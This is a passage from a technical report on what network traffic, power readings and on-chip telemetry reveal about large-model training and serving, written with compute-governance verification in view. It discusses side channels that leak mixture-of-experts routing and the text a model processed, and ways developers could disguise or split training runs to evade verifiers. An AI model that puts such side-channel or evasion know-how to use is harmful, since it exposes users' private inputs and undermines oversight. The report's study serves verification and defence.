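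An observer could get the missing number from NVLink records. On average, seven of a token's eight copies cross NVLink, because one in eight is for an expert on the GPU that forwards them. That comes to 205 MB per GPU per dispatch, from which the observer would again calculate k = 8. However, each GPU in DeepSeek-V3's training holds four experts, and a token may choose two on the same GPU. If the software sends only one copy in that case, a token goes to about 7.4 GPUs on average, and the observer would underestimate k.

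The observer also has to separate one exchange from the next. DeepSeek-V3's training schedule runs the forward pass of one microbatch alongside the backward pass of another, so their all-to-alls overlap. DeepSeek-V4 overlaps transfers even within a layer, by processing the layer's experts in small waves. While one wave computes, tokens for the next are arriving and results from finished experts are being sent back.

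If only totals per microbatch are available, they don't determine k, because they depend on the number of MoE layers multiplied by the number of other servers each token goes to. A DeepSeek-V3 pipeline stage with four MoE layers would send about 21 times as many bytes to other servers in all-to-alls as in pipeline messages. A stage with two MoE layers that send each token to seven other servers would have the same ratio.

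#### How balance and shared chips blur the picture

Traffic can show how unevenly the router spreads tokens. *Ofan* (2026) took the routing choices in one layer of Qwen3-235B, an open model with 128 experts per layer, and calculated the traffic for 128 GPUs with one expert each. The average GPU sent 492 MB between servers, which matches what the formula gives for about 8,000 tokens per GPU. The busiest GPU received 728 MB, or 1.48 times the average. The paper simulated the traffic and used synthetic input tokens, so these figures only illustrate how skewed real training might be.

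This imbalance appears in only one direction of each exchange. In a dispatch, every GPU sends nearly the same amount whichever experts the router picks, but it receives more if its own experts are popular. In a combine, it sends more if its experts are popular. A count of sent bytes that covers both exchanges would therefore understate the imbalance. If both exchanges use 16-bit values, the busiest GPU's total would be 1.24 times the average instead of 1.48.

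Developers try to avoid such imbalance because the other GPUs have to wait for the busiest one. If every expert received the same number of tokens, every GPU would receive the same amount of data, regardless of which tokens went to which expert. An observer would learn that the load is balanced but nothing about individual experts. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the load stayed well balanced throughout training.

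Liao and colleagues found that the differences between experts shrank as Mixtral's training went on, because the training objective penalised imbalance. Even so, only a few pairs of GPUs exchanged heavy traffic. Flow records can therefore show a pattern even when the totals for each GPU look balanced.

Uneven load between experts is even harder to detect when a chip holds several of them, because the observer sees only their combined traffic. Suppose one of four experts on a GPU receives twice the average number of tokens. If the other three receive the average, the GPU's total is only 25% too high. If they receive two thirds of the average, the total is exactly average and the observer can't detect the busy expert. The observer also can't tell from the total how many experts there are, because 64 GPUs could hold 64, 128 or 256 experts and produce the same volume for the same k.

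Inference is often less balanced than training. *HarMoEny* (2025) describes a test in which the most popular experts were all on one of eight GPUs, and the other seven were idle more than 82% of the time. Operators counter this by copying popular experts onto additional GPUs. In *Ofan*, this reduced the busiest GPU's load from 1.48 to 1.13 times the average. DeepSeek periodically changes which experts it duplicates, for instance every ten minutes, so an observer can't assume that a GPU keeps the same experts for long.

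### Which experts each token used

A complete record of expert choices reveals far more than the size and balance of the groups. In *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) tested whether such a record is enough to reconstruct the text the model processed. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that picks four of 32 experts for every token in each of its 24 layers. They ran the model on 100 million tokens of web text and trained a decoder to predict the tokens from the lists of chosen experts.

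The decoder recovered 91.2% of the tokens exactly on new text from the same collection, cut into sequences of 32 tokens. A simpler decoder that looked at each token separately recovered 63.1%. The first decoder did better because it could also use the expert choices of neighbouring tokens.

Nuriyev and Kulp started from complete and correct records of expert choices, which they did not obtain from traffic or any other side channel. They also assumed that the attacker knows which model is running and can collect matching pairs of text and expert choices. When they replaced some choices with random ones, accuracy fell, but the decoder still recovered part of the text. They did not test records that cover only some layers, sequences much longer than 32 tokens, or a decoder trained on one model and used on another.

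These assumptions are especially hard to meet for a model in training. An outside observer has no copy of the new model to collect matching pairs from, and the model's router changes during training. DeepSeek-V4 is a partial exception because its first MoE layers choose experts with a fixed hash of the token's identity. In those layers, a given token always goes to the same experts, regardless of context or stage of training.

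#### Why totals contain so much less

A link total combines the traffic of many tokens, so it doesn't show which token went to which expert. There are 35,960 ways to choose four experts out of 32, so one token's choice in one layer of gpt-oss-20b, which the total hides, can hold at most 15.1 bits of information. Nuriyev and Kulp give an upper bound of about 363 bits for all 24 layers, but estimate that the real figure is no more than 206 bits because the router uses some combinations much more often than others. Identifying one token from the model's vocabulary of about 201,000 takes at most 17.6 bits, so a record of the token's choices across all layers could hold more than enough information to identify it.

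Suppose each of 32 experts has its own GPU, and an observer knows only how many tokens each GPU received in one layer. For a batch of 4,096 tokens, this gives 32 numbers between 0 and 4,096. Each number can hold about 12 bits, so together they can hold about 384 bits, or 0.09 bits per token.

| Tokens added together | Most that the 32 totals can hold, per token and layer | Most that the full record can hold |
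|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.09 bits | 15.1 bits |
| 32 | 5.0 bits | 15.1 bits |
| 1 | 15.1 bits | 15.1 bits |

Over all 24 layers, the totals for 4,096 tokens hold at most 2.3 bits of information per token. The real amount would be lower, because a balanced router keeps every total near 512. Totals in training also tend to cover more tokens. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, a byte counter at one GPU combines tokens from all 64 members of the group, or about 262,000 per microbatch. Flow records could separate the senders, but forwarding inside the servers obscures which GPU each token came from and which GPU it was going to.

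#### What totals reveal about the kind of text

Totals can still reveal what kind of data a model is processing, even if they can't identify individual tokens. Yang and Liu (2026) tested this in *CipherGenome* with a model of DNA sequences that has eight experts in each of 24 layers. A simple classifier had to identify which of 16 organisms a sequence came from, using the number of tokens per expert, rounded up to multiples of 256. It was right 54.9% of the time for sequences of 1,024 tokens and 78.8% for sequences of 4,096 tokens, compared with 6.25% for random guessing.

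Adding up more tokens therefore made this task easier, because random variation averages out and the organism's typical profile remains. A training batch is harder to identify, since it usually mixes documents from many sources. An observer might still be able to distinguish a run on code from one on general text. *TopoEP* (2026) measured expert loads in an open Qwen3 model on mathematical problems and on code, and found that between six and seven of the eight busiest experts typically stayed the same from one microbatch to the next. This stability would help a classifier, but *TopoEP* aimed to balance the load and did not try to identify the data.

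In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in ordinary language. They compared prompts about different illnesses in DeepSeek-V2 Lite, a small model with 1,664 experts in total. The loads of 353 experts differed significantly between prompts about the common cold and prompts about haemophilia, but only 85 did between liver cancer and colon cancer, so the totals revealed less when the topics were more similar.

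Expert use averaged over a text may also help reveal whether a developer used that text to fine-tune a model. In *When Routing Reveals Membership*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) added such averages to an attack based on the model's outputs. With false alarms held at 1%, the share of fine-tuning texts that the attack recognised rose by 2.7 to 9.4 percentage points. For one of the three models tested, the attack recognised 85% to 94% of them from the outputs alone. An observer of network traffic wouldn't have those outputs or separate averages for each text.

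### Why small inference batches are more revealing

When a language model generates text, it produces one token at a time for each user, so a batch contains far fewer tokens than in training. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* gives an idealised calculation that assumes about 32 tokens per GPU and one expert on each GPU. DeepSeek's technical report describes a real deployment of this kind with 320 GPUs. Its GPUs send tokens directly over InfiniBand, without forwarding them over NVLink, so the destination in each flow record would be the GPU that holds the chosen expert.

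If a GPU has 32 tokens and each is routed to eight of 256 experts, each expert receives one token from that GPU on average. Each copy of a token takes up 7,168 bytes in a dispatch, so an observer who knew the size of every flow could tell whether the GPU sent zero, one, two or more tokens to a given expert. The observer could not tell which of the 32 tokens went to which expert.

With one token per GPU, that last uncertainty disappears, and an observer who knows where each expert is can tell which experts were chosen from which GPUs receive data. Batches this small do occur, for example in tests in *Obaleth* (2026), which presents a compiler for communication software. The paper also shows that the amount sent depends on the software as well as the routing. Sending only the rows that contained real tokens, instead of filling the space reserved for the largest possible batch, reduced the bytes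 sent by 58%. If the software always fills the reserved space, the traffic shows the size of the buffer rather than the load.

Small batches can also occur during training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and learns from their scores. *DeepSeek-V4* notes that this generation phase often ends with small batches, when only the longest answers are still unfinished. For an observer, this phase would be more like inference than like ordinary training with 4,096-token microbatches.

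In either case, the observer would need very detailed records. In DeepSeek's idealised calculation, one layer's dispatch and combine together take about 121 microseconds for 32 tokens. A counter read once a second would add up thousands of exchanges across all layers and many generated tokens, so the problem of large totals would return. Even with a record of every exchange, the observer would have to match each one to a layer and follow the same user's text from one token to the next.

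### Has anyone recovered routing from network traffic?

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have recovered expert choices from interconnect traffic. Liao and colleagues recorded both expert loads and traffic matrices in a production cluster, but they did so to design a better network. *FAST* and *Ofan* also study how routing shapes traffic, but neither infers routing from traffic.

Researchers have recovered expert choices through other side channels. Ding and colleagues used shared memory and caches on CPUs, and performance counters and address-translation caches on GPUs. They report inferring patients' private inputs from health records with 99.8% success and reconstructing a model's responses with 92.8% success. Their attacks require a malicious program on the same machine as the model. *GATEBLEED* (2025) identified the chosen expert from the way a processor switches part of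 its circuitry on and off. Its model had only two experts, and accuracy reached 100% only when one was at least eight layers deeper than the other.

Nuriyev and Kulp argue that if experts sit on different machines in a data centre, an attacker might only need to detect which GPU is active at each moment, and could then use frequencies to work out which experts each GPU holds. If every GPU holds a single expert, its activity identifies that expert directly. They did not test this attack. Their decoder would need a record of the expert choices for each token, and extracting that record from traffic has not been demonstrated.

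## When do traffic patterns mislead, and does encryption hide them?

To infer a training configuration from traffic, an observer has to assume how the software moves data, for example that GPUs add up gradients in a ring and that all copies of the model synchronise at every step. Developers often depart from these assumptions to make training faster or cheaper, and each departure invalidates some inferences but not others.

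### When the switches do the adding

The volume formulas for the 512-GPU example, like those of Li and colleagues, assume a ring all-reduce, in which the GPUs add up the data. With in-network reduction, the switches do this instead. NVIDIA calls its version SHARP (Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol). *From the NYU Ultracomputer to Modern Exascale* (2026) describes how InfiniBand switches intercept the gradients, add them at the full speed of the link and send the sum back to the servers. *TokenWeave* (2025) describes a similar function in the NVLink switches of Hopper and later systems. A GPU reads from or writes to a multicast address, which stands for memory on every GPU in the group, and the switch adds the data on a read or copies it on a write.

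*INC-MoE* (2026) calculates that with in-network reduction, each GPU sends only as many bytes as its buffer holds. With a ring, each GPU sends the same amount in a group of two, but 1.75 times as much in a group of eight.

In the 512-GPU example, the gradient burst would shrink from 3.83 to 2.19 GB. An observer who still divided by 1.75 would estimate a model of 40 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. On NVLink, the ratio of tensor to pipeline transfers would fall from 14 to about 8, and the ring formula would then give TP = 5. The observer could at least notice this second error, because a server's eight GPUs can't be divided evenly into groups of five.

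Comparing sent and received bytes can also reveal in-network reduction. In a ring, every GPU sends as much as it receives. In an in-network all-gather among eight GPUs, each one sends its own eighth of the data and receives the other seven eighths, and in a reduce-scatter it does the reverse. A complete all-reduce combines both operations, so the bytes sent and received balance out. Under full sharding, however, all-gathers outnumber reduce-scatters, so each GPU would receive noticeably more than it sends.

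The same all-reduce can leave very different totals. The table compares four methods for eight GPUs with K bytes each.

| Method | Sent per GPU | Received per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Every GPU sends its whole buffer to all the others | 7K | 7K |
| Ring | 1.75K | 1.75K |
| The switch adds, and each GPU requests an eighth of the sum | About K | About K |
| The switch adds, and each GPU requests the whole sum | About 8K | About K |

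*The Life of a Token* (2026) describes the top row's method as simple but inefficient. *SiFAR* (2026) proposes the bottom row's method for inference, where messages are small and delay matters more than volume. The switch fetches every GPU's buffer again for each of the eight requests, which explains the 8K. Training software is unlikely to use this method for large exchanges. In *SiFAR*'s measurements, the delay of an in-switch reduce-scatter stayed nearly constant only up to 64 KB, and a tensor exchange in the 512-GPU example uses a buffer about 2,000 times as large.

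*A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference in Shared-Memory Network* (2026) reports that in NVIDIA's NVLink version, some data makes a redundant trip from the switch to a GPU and back, so the real volume is slightly above K. It also reports that the switches can't add compressed values that come with separate scaling factors, so inference software has to keep activations in 16-bit formats when the switches do the addition. An observer who knew that the switches were adding could therefore rule out some 8-bit formats and estimate the number of activations with less uncertainty.

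On the outer network, in-network reduction may change which devices appear to communicate, as well as the volume of traffic. Flow records could show each network card exchanging gradients with a switch instead of with the next GPU in a ring. LLMPrism, which groups GPUs that exchange data directly, would then miss the links it needs to identify a data-parallel group. SkeletonHunter should be less affected because it compares only the rhythm of each card's throughput.

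### When timing and location mislead

Overlapping communication with computation changes when bytes are sent but not how many. In the 512-GPU example, a GPU can start sending gradients only during the last backward pass, which takes about 0.12 seconds, so the burst would still stand out in one-second readings. Full sharding that gathers the parameters for every microbatch instead sends about 124 GB over a step of roughly seven seconds, or about 140 gigabits per second throughout, so SkeletonHunter would find no clear burst. Overlap also makes gaps in the traffic a poor measure of how long GPUs are idle, because a GPU may be computing while its link carries no traffic.

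Packet spraying misleads observers who read counters between switches, but not those who read server-facing ports. With 16 spine switches, one spine port would carry only 239 MB of a GPU's gradient burst, and an observer who mistook this for the whole burst would estimate that the model has 4.4 billion parameters. Ratios between transfers stay the same because spraying divides every transfer by the same number.

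When several jobs share a cluster, they compete for the network and slow each other down. Step lengths and durations become less reliable, although each job still sends the same number of bytes. If two jobs share a port, an observer could tell them apart by their rhythms if their steps took five and seven seconds, but might mistake them for one job if their steps were equally long.

A single network connection can mix several transfers. According to Huang and colleagues, ByteDance's software sends many logical connections between two machines over one network connection, and cuts large messages into fragments so that it can alternate between them. The size of a flow therefore doesn't equal the size of any one transfer. Counting connected machines can also overestimate the number of trainers. In one training test of their system, 346 trainers exchanged data with 124 parameter servers, so an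 observer who counted every connected machine as a trainer would report 470.

Context parallelism makes model copies harder to count. Members of a context-parallel group hold the same parameters and process different parts of the same texts, so training software usually combines their gradients with those of the data-parallel copies. With DP 8 and CP 2, an observer who counted every member of this exchange would report 16 copies instead of 8, each processing half as many tokens, though the total tokens per step would still be correct. If part of the exchange stays on NVLink, which the records don't cover, the observer can get TP wrong instead, as described earlier. When a context-parallel group spans several servers, its members also pass keys and values to each other over the outer network. With chunks of equal length, these messages have a constant size, so LLMPrism would probably label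 them as pipeline traffic and overestimate PP.

In reinforcement learning, GPUs exchange no gradients while the model generates answers, because generation uses only forward passes. The time between gradient bursts therefore depends partly on how long the answers are, which makes the rhythm that SkeletonHunter measures less regular. An observer who estimated total computation from the training steps alone would miss all the computation spent on generation.

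Some developers may also generate the answers on separate GPUs, which could look like a different job. But the training GPUs have to send those GPUs updated parameters periodically. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a full copy at 16 bits per value is 140 GB. An observer who noticed these large one-way transfers could work out that both groups of GPUs belong to the same run.

### Training that rarely synchronises

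Low-communication training poses a bigger problem for anyone who wants to count the accelerators in a run. The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training). It divides the accelerators into M groups, called learners, each with a complete copy of the model. Every learner trains on its own data for H steps. The learners then calculate how far their parameters have moved and average the differences,

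Δ = (1/M) × Σ (parameters of learner m before the H steps − parameters after them),

and a second optimizer uses this average to update the shared model. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) puts H in the hundreds.

Suppose each of the eight copies in the 512-GPU example becomes a learner, and H is 100. The difference has one value per parameter, as the gradients do, so each exchange is still 3.83 GB per GPU if the learners use a ring and 16-bit values. The exchange now happens about every 12 minutes instead of every seven seconds. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) points out that DiLoCo reduces total traffic between learners by a factor of H but leaves the peak unchanged. An observer who records the burst can therefore still estimate the model's parameter count.

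The size of the run is easier to get wrong. LLMPrism's published test used one minute of flow records. A random minute would miss the exchange about nine times in ten, and the run would then look like eight unrelated jobs with 64 GPUs each. Keeping records for hours or days could prevent this mistake.

A variant called Streaming DiLoCo also lowers the peak by cutting the model into fragments and synchronising them at different steps. With 24 fragments, each synchronised once every 24 steps, each GPU would send about 160 MB per step. This is less than the 1.07 GB of pipeline messages that a GPU in the middle of the pipeline sends, so the exchange would no longer stand out. An observer who mistook one fragment for a full set of gradients would estimate a model of 2.9 billion parameters.

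Google's Decoupled DiLoCo goes further by having learners communicate directly only when one has to catch up after a long failure. Otherwise, each learner sends fragments to a central synchroniser, which runs on machines without accelerators, and receives updated fragments in return. Flow records would therefore connect the learners mainly through the synchroniser. An observer who ignored machines without accelerators, a sensible way to exclude storage servers, would again find several separate jobs.

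The learners in this system don't wait for each other, so their timing can differ. In an experiment with two generations of TPU, the slowest learners were 18% behind the fastest, and the Google team then added a further 10% variation in speed. In another experiment, the number of learners changed during the run, at times rising from four to as many as 16 and then falling again. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces exact global synchronisation with approximate mixing, so there may be no single exchange that includes every learner.

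Developers have less evidence that these methods work for the largest models. Google's team trained dense models with up to 9 billion parameters and got results close to those of ordinary data parallelism, using about a hundredth of the bandwidth. The team used on the order of a thousand physical chips, and its figures for millions of chips come from simulated failures. It also notes that *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* found lower model quality with a DiLoCo variant than with data-parallel training.

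Even when low-communication training works, the accelerators inside each learner still divide the model and data in the usual ways and synchronise at every step. An observer could therefore recover the configuration of one learner but fail to notice that it was part of a larger run.

### What encryption hides

Encryption hides the content of a transfer, such as activations, gradients and parameters, but not its timing or approximate size. Switches also use addresses to forward data, so the network can't encrypt those addresses. This applies to NVLink, InfiniBand and Ethernet. An encrypted tunnel between two gateways can hide which machines behind them are communicating, but the operator can still observe the traffic between each machine and its gateway.

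Encryption leaves a packet tap with little more information than a flow record, but it hides almost nothing that flow records and byte counters capture. LLMPrism and SkeletonHunter don't use packet contents, and the calculations for the 512-GPU example use only sizes, times and which accelerators communicate, so all of them would also work on encrypted traffic.

Encrypted traffic can still reveal information about training, as a study of federated learning shows. In federated learning, devices train a shared model on their own data and send only model updates to a server, much as DiLoCo's learners do. In *FLARE*, Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues (2025) connected three different devices to a server over encrypted Wi-Fi. An observer at the access point recorded only the size, direction and timing of packets. From these records, a classifier had to tell whether a device was training a convolutional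 network, a type common in image recognition, or a recurrent network, which processes sequences.

The classifier reached F1 scores of 98% to 99% when tested only on models from its training data, and 88% to 91% with unfamiliar models. The method worked best with about four to seven minutes of traffic. Shorter recordings contained too little information, and recordings of more than ten minutes averaged away the distinctive patterns.

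This is good evidence that encryption doesn't hide broad differences between models, but weaker evidence about what caused the differences in traffic. The recurrent networks all trained on sequences, while the convolutional networks trained largely on images, so the classifier may have partly relied on differences between datasets. Updates also take up four bytes per parameter in this system, so model size alone could identify a model. The traffic didn't clearly distinguish similar designs such as ResNet and DenseNet, both convolutional networks. Shuvo and colleagues tested no transformers and did not try to recover how a developer divides a model across accelerators.

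### How far confidential computing reaches

Cloud customers can increasingly encrypt this traffic through confidential computing, which is meant to protect their data even from the machine's operator. The hardware encrypts memory and links with keys that the operator doesn't have, and signs a statement of which software is running so that the customer can check it. This is harder across several GPUs than on one because the links between them need protection too.

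| NVIDIA system | GPUs in one protected group | NVLink encryption |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 servers | 8 | No |
| HGX B200 and B300 servers | Up to 8 | Yes |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 72 | Yes, according to NVIDIA |

NVIDIA protects the eight GPUs and four switches of an H100 or H200 server as a unit, but leaves NVLink unencrypted for speed. Its newer Blackwell servers, the B200 and B300, can encrypt NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs. A user in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* confirms that this works on eight-GPU B200 systems with newer drivers. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims that the Vera Rubin rack protects 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and their interconnects as a single domain. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave among the cloud providers adopting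 NVIDIA's confidential computing. It also relays NVIDIA's claim that its networking software can encrypt traffic end to end at up to 800 gigabits per second.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much the protection slows training on one server with eight B200s. A training step for a dense model with 41 billion parameters took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95, or 13% longer. The increase was 11% for a mixture-of-experts model and 24% for the dense model in an 8-bit format. They attribute the slowdown to encrypted traffic between GPUs. They work for Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in confidential computing, and they did not test whether the protection holds against an attacker. They also seem to understate the loss of all-reduce speed, which they report as 10%, although the speeds they list fall from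 185 to 156 GB per second, a 16% drop.

This protection also changes some traffic patterns. Asad and Grunseid report that NVIDIA blocks multicast over the NVLink switches in confidential mode. The in-network reduction described in *TokenWeave* relies on multicast addresses, so software may have to go back to adding on the GPUs. If the software uses a ring, the simple volume formula would apply again, and encryption would make the configuration easier to infer from byte counts.

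Confidential mode disables detailed profiling and precise GPU timers inside the server so that they don't leak protected data. But Asad and Grunseid could still read the GPUs' power draw and utilisation, and the mode doesn't stop an operator from reading counters on the outer network.

Performance still suffers most in traffic between servers. In confidential mode on this hardware, a network card can't read GPU memory directly, so the data has to go through the CPU. Asad and Grunseid's encrypted path between GPU and CPU carries about 10 GB per second, though they did not measure training across servers. At that rate, the 4.9 GB that each GPU sends to other servers in the 512-GPU example would take about half a second per step on this path alone. A new standard for attaching devices securely, TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol), could let the data bypass the CPU once GPUs, network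 cards and drivers all support it.

### What it would cost to hide the pattern

Because encryption leaves sizes and times visible, a developer who wants to hide its configuration has to change the traffic itself. With constant-rate padding, each network card sends data at a fixed rate and fills the gaps with dummy data, so a byte counter always shows the same rate. If the developer encrypts both the real and the dummy data, an observer can't tell them apart.

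The extra traffic from padding depends on how busy the link was before. In the 512-GPU example, a GPU in the middle of the pipeline sends 4.9 GB per step on the outer network. At 400 trillion operations per second per GPU, the computation in a step takes about 4.3 seconds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the capacity of a 400-gigabit port at 50 GB per second in each direction, so the port could send 215 GB in that time. The real traffic uses about 2.3% of this capacity, and padding to the full rate would multiply the traffic by about 44. If tensor exchanges and pipeline idle time stretch the step to a little over seven seconds, as in the earlier estimate, the factor rises to about 75.

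The developer has usually paid for the link already, so much of the added burden would be energy use and congestion. If several jobs share a cluster's spine switches, there might not be enough capacity for every card to send at full speed. Padding NVLink would increase traffic by a smaller factor, because tensor exchanges already use much more of its capacity. At the 1,500 gigabits per second assumed earlier, the factor would be roughly three to five.

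A developer could save bandwidth by padding to a lower rate. At 40 gigabits per second, the outer network would carry about 4.4 times the original traffic over 4.3 seconds. But the card could not exceed that rate, so the gradient burst would take nearly 0.8 seconds instead of 0.08. Unless the software overlapped the extra transfer time with computation, the step would take about 0.7 seconds longer.

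A constant total rate doesn't hide which GPUs exchange data. Hiding that from flow records would also require each GPU to send equal amounts to GPUs it otherwise wouldn't contact. If a GPU in the example divided its 50 GB per second equally among the 63 others on its rail, each would receive about 0.8 GB per second. The 3.83 GB it sends to its neighbour in the gradient ring would then take almost five seconds, longer than all the computation in the step. A different all-reduce method could spread the gradients over more GPUs, but pipeline messages would still have only one destination in each direction.

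Padding can add much less traffic if the developer wants to hide only one quantity. For example, mixture-of-experts software that always fills its buffers hides how many tokens each expert received. Based on the 58% saving in the *Obaleth* tests, this takes about 2.4 times as much traffic as sending only the real tokens.

Developers could also disguise one kind of workload as another, so a traffic pattern is weaker evidence when they have a reason to mislead the observer. Padding traffic so that every card always sends at the same rate is a more open way to hide the workload, but it removes evidence that a verifier may need. Each card's byte counts are then the same whether the cluster is training a model, serving users or doing nothing.

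## What would a verifier want to learn from this traffic, and can the traffic tell?

A verifier usually needs to know much less than the full training configuration, but its conclusions have to hold even if the developer or the operator tries to mislead it. For example, a rule might limit how much computation goes into one model. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites a US executive order, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, that required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. To check such a rule, a verifier would want to know how many chips work on one run, and whether they train a model or only serve one to users. If developers have to declare their work, the verifier also needs to check that the chips are doing the declared work. Another kind of rule would prevent large runs by keeping small groups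 of chips apart, and the verifier would have to confirm that the groups are separate.

Cloud providers already hold some of this information. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) reviews what providers collect, based on conversations, privacy policies and other public material.

| Record | Do providers already collect it? | What a verifier could use it for |
|---|---|---|
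| Hardware rented and hours used | Yes, for billing | An upper limit on one customer's chips and computation |
| Power use, and network bandwidth between servers | Yes, to keep the service running | Signs of training, and of servers that work together |
| How busy each accelerator and its memory are | Some do | Signs of training |
| Code, data and training settings | No | A direct check of a declaration |

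Heim and colleagues consider billing records very hard for customers to falsify. Customers could change how a job uses power or the network, though this would probably slow the job. Billing records are less useful when a developer owns its data centres, because the company under inspection then keeps the records itself. Heim and colleagues suggest that regulators may need whistleblower schemes or direct inspections in such cases.

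### How many chips work on one run?

At 400 trillion operations per second per GPU, the 512-GPU run from the earlier example would need more than 15 years to reach 10²⁶ operations. A run on 16,000 such GPUs would need about six months, and one on 100,000 GPUs about a month. To enforce a threshold of this size, a verifier needs to know whether tens of thousands of chips are working on the same model, but it doesn't need an exact count.

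Inspectors can count the chips at a site, and billing records show how many each customer rents. Either number gives an upper limit on the size of a run without any traffic data. Traffic data becomes useful when that limit is too high to rule out a large run, for instance when an operator with 50,000 chips says the chips are working on hundreds of unrelated jobs. Inspectors can test that claim with flow records, which LLMPrism can use to sort chips into jobs.

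Traffic gives stronger evidence that chips are working on the same training run than that they are working on separate ones. If flow records show 30,000 chips exchanging gradients in step, the operator can hardly claim that the jobs are unrelated. If they show 60 separate groups of 500, the groups may really be separate, or they may belong to one run that synchronises rarely or over links that the records don't cover. LLMPrism's published test doesn't establish whether flow records are enough to distinguish these cases, because the developers of the tested jobs had no reason to make one run look like several.

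Developers could also divide a run between cloud providers so that each provider's share stays below the threshold. Heim and colleagues expect a single provider to notice a run spread over its own data centres fairly easily, but several providers would have to pool their records to notice a run split between them. They argue that a well-chosen threshold makes such a split impractical. If the threshold is just above the computation used to train the largest current models, and the next generation needs ten times as much, a developer would have to find more than ten providers with enough chips.

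A run divided between sites has to send training traffic over their uplinks, though perhaps not much. Suppose the eight copies of the model in the 512-GPU example ran at eight sites and used DiLoCo, the low-communication method, to synchronise every 100 steps. Each site would send about 245 GB every 12 minutes, an average of 2.7 gigabits per second. That is less than 3% of one 100-gigabit line, so a verifier who had only daily totals could easily overlook it. It would be much easier to spot in flow records, which would show the same few sites exchanging the same amount at regular intervals.

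### Do the chips train a model or only serve one?

The clearest sign of training is the regular burst of gradients that copies of the model exchange. Ordinary serving produces nothing similar. The chips that share one copy still exchange data, but separate copies answer different users and have no gradients to combine.

The absence of such bursts proves much less, because gradients may stay on NVLink inside a rack, or the developer may synchronise only every few hundred steps. LLMPrism and SkeletonHunter also assume that a job is training, so their results don't show how often an observer would mistake serving for training or the reverse.

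Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that providers could probably distinguish large-scale training from inference with the data they already had. They also warned that the patterns used to tell them apart would shift as algorithms and hardware changed. Two studies from 2026 tested the idea, but neither measured traffic between accelerators.

#### Readings from the chip

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs provide once per second without slowing the job: how busy the processor is, how busy the memory is, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over PCIe. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine GPU models. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, using 30 seconds of readings at a time.

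About 3% of the cases without training set off a false alarm. At that rate, a site with 100,000 GPUs that only serve models would have around 3,000 wrongly flagged at any moment. A verifier could remove random errors by combining many readings, but not errors caused by a type of inference that always resembles training. The verifier could also ignore scattered alarms and look for thousands of GPUs flagged together, since a large training run needs many chips.

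Almost half of the training runs were attempts to disguise training as something else. The classifier averaged 92.2% accuracy on types of disguise that were missing from its training data. The hardest type to detect mixed a lot of inference with a light form of fine-tuning, which updates only a small set of added parameters. Its designers knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked. The classifier detected only 42.6% of these runs before it was trained on examples of this disguise, and all of them afterwards.

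Rahman and Tajdari argue that physical differences between training and inference help the verifier. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so training uses about three times as much energy per token as inference. However, a verifier who reads a power meter doesn't know how many tokens the GPU processed. In a separate test of theirs, the amount of arithmetic per byte read from memory, a standard measure, fell within the range typical of training for 101 of 286 inference set-ups. The classifier therefore has to use how the readings change over time as well as their level.

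#### Power measured from outside

An operator who controls the software could forge on-chip readings or replay old ones. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this by clamping a probe around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200 GPU. They made 930 five-second recordings, at ten million samples per second, of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

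The most recognisable part of training was the optimizer update at the end of each step, when the GPU spends more time moving data than calculating and its power briefly drops. Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded four ways of disguising training, which cut its speed by 28% to 69%. For three of them, the classifier caught at least 99% of the recordings, even when it had no examples of that method. For the fourth, which again mixed light fine-tuning with inference, it caught 48% to 88%. That rose to at least 98% after they added a rule to detect the drop in power.

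Every training recording in the study contained at least one complete optimizer update, but a five-second recording of a large run often would not. A step in the 512-GPU example takes a little over seven seconds, so roughly three in ten such recordings would miss the update. With the 30-second steps that Liu and colleagues describe at Alibaba, about five in six would miss it. A verifier could record for longer, but the 97% figure doesn't show how well the method works on long steps. It also comes from a single GPU and models of at most 21 billion parameters.

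#### When traffic adds something

Both classifiers work on one GPU at a time. They could show that 10,000 GPUs are all training, but not whether they are training one large model or a thousand small ones. To check compliance with a rule about the size of a training run, a verifier would still need flow records or some other evidence that the chips work together.

Traffic may also help when a customer rents whole machines and controls their software. The customer could falsify the GPUs' readings but not the counters on the provider's switches. An external power probe has the same advantage, but someone has to install it and protect it from tampering.

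It is less clear how much measuring traffic would improve the classification itself. Rahman and Tajdari detected disguised training on several GPUs in 99.6% to 100% of cases. They credit this partly to NVLink traffic and write that the classifier learned to recognise all-gathers and reduce-scatters. But none of their nine readings measures NVLink, so the classifier could only have picked up indirect effects of this traffic, such as changes in power or in how busy the GPU was. They list NVLink throughput as a signal that a future monitor could add.

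The tests covered at most eight GPUs in one machine, so no gradients crossed a network between servers. In a larger run, gradients would normally cross PCIe on their way to the network card. The classifier already measures PCIe traffic, so its readings might include some of the evidence that traffic between servers would provide.

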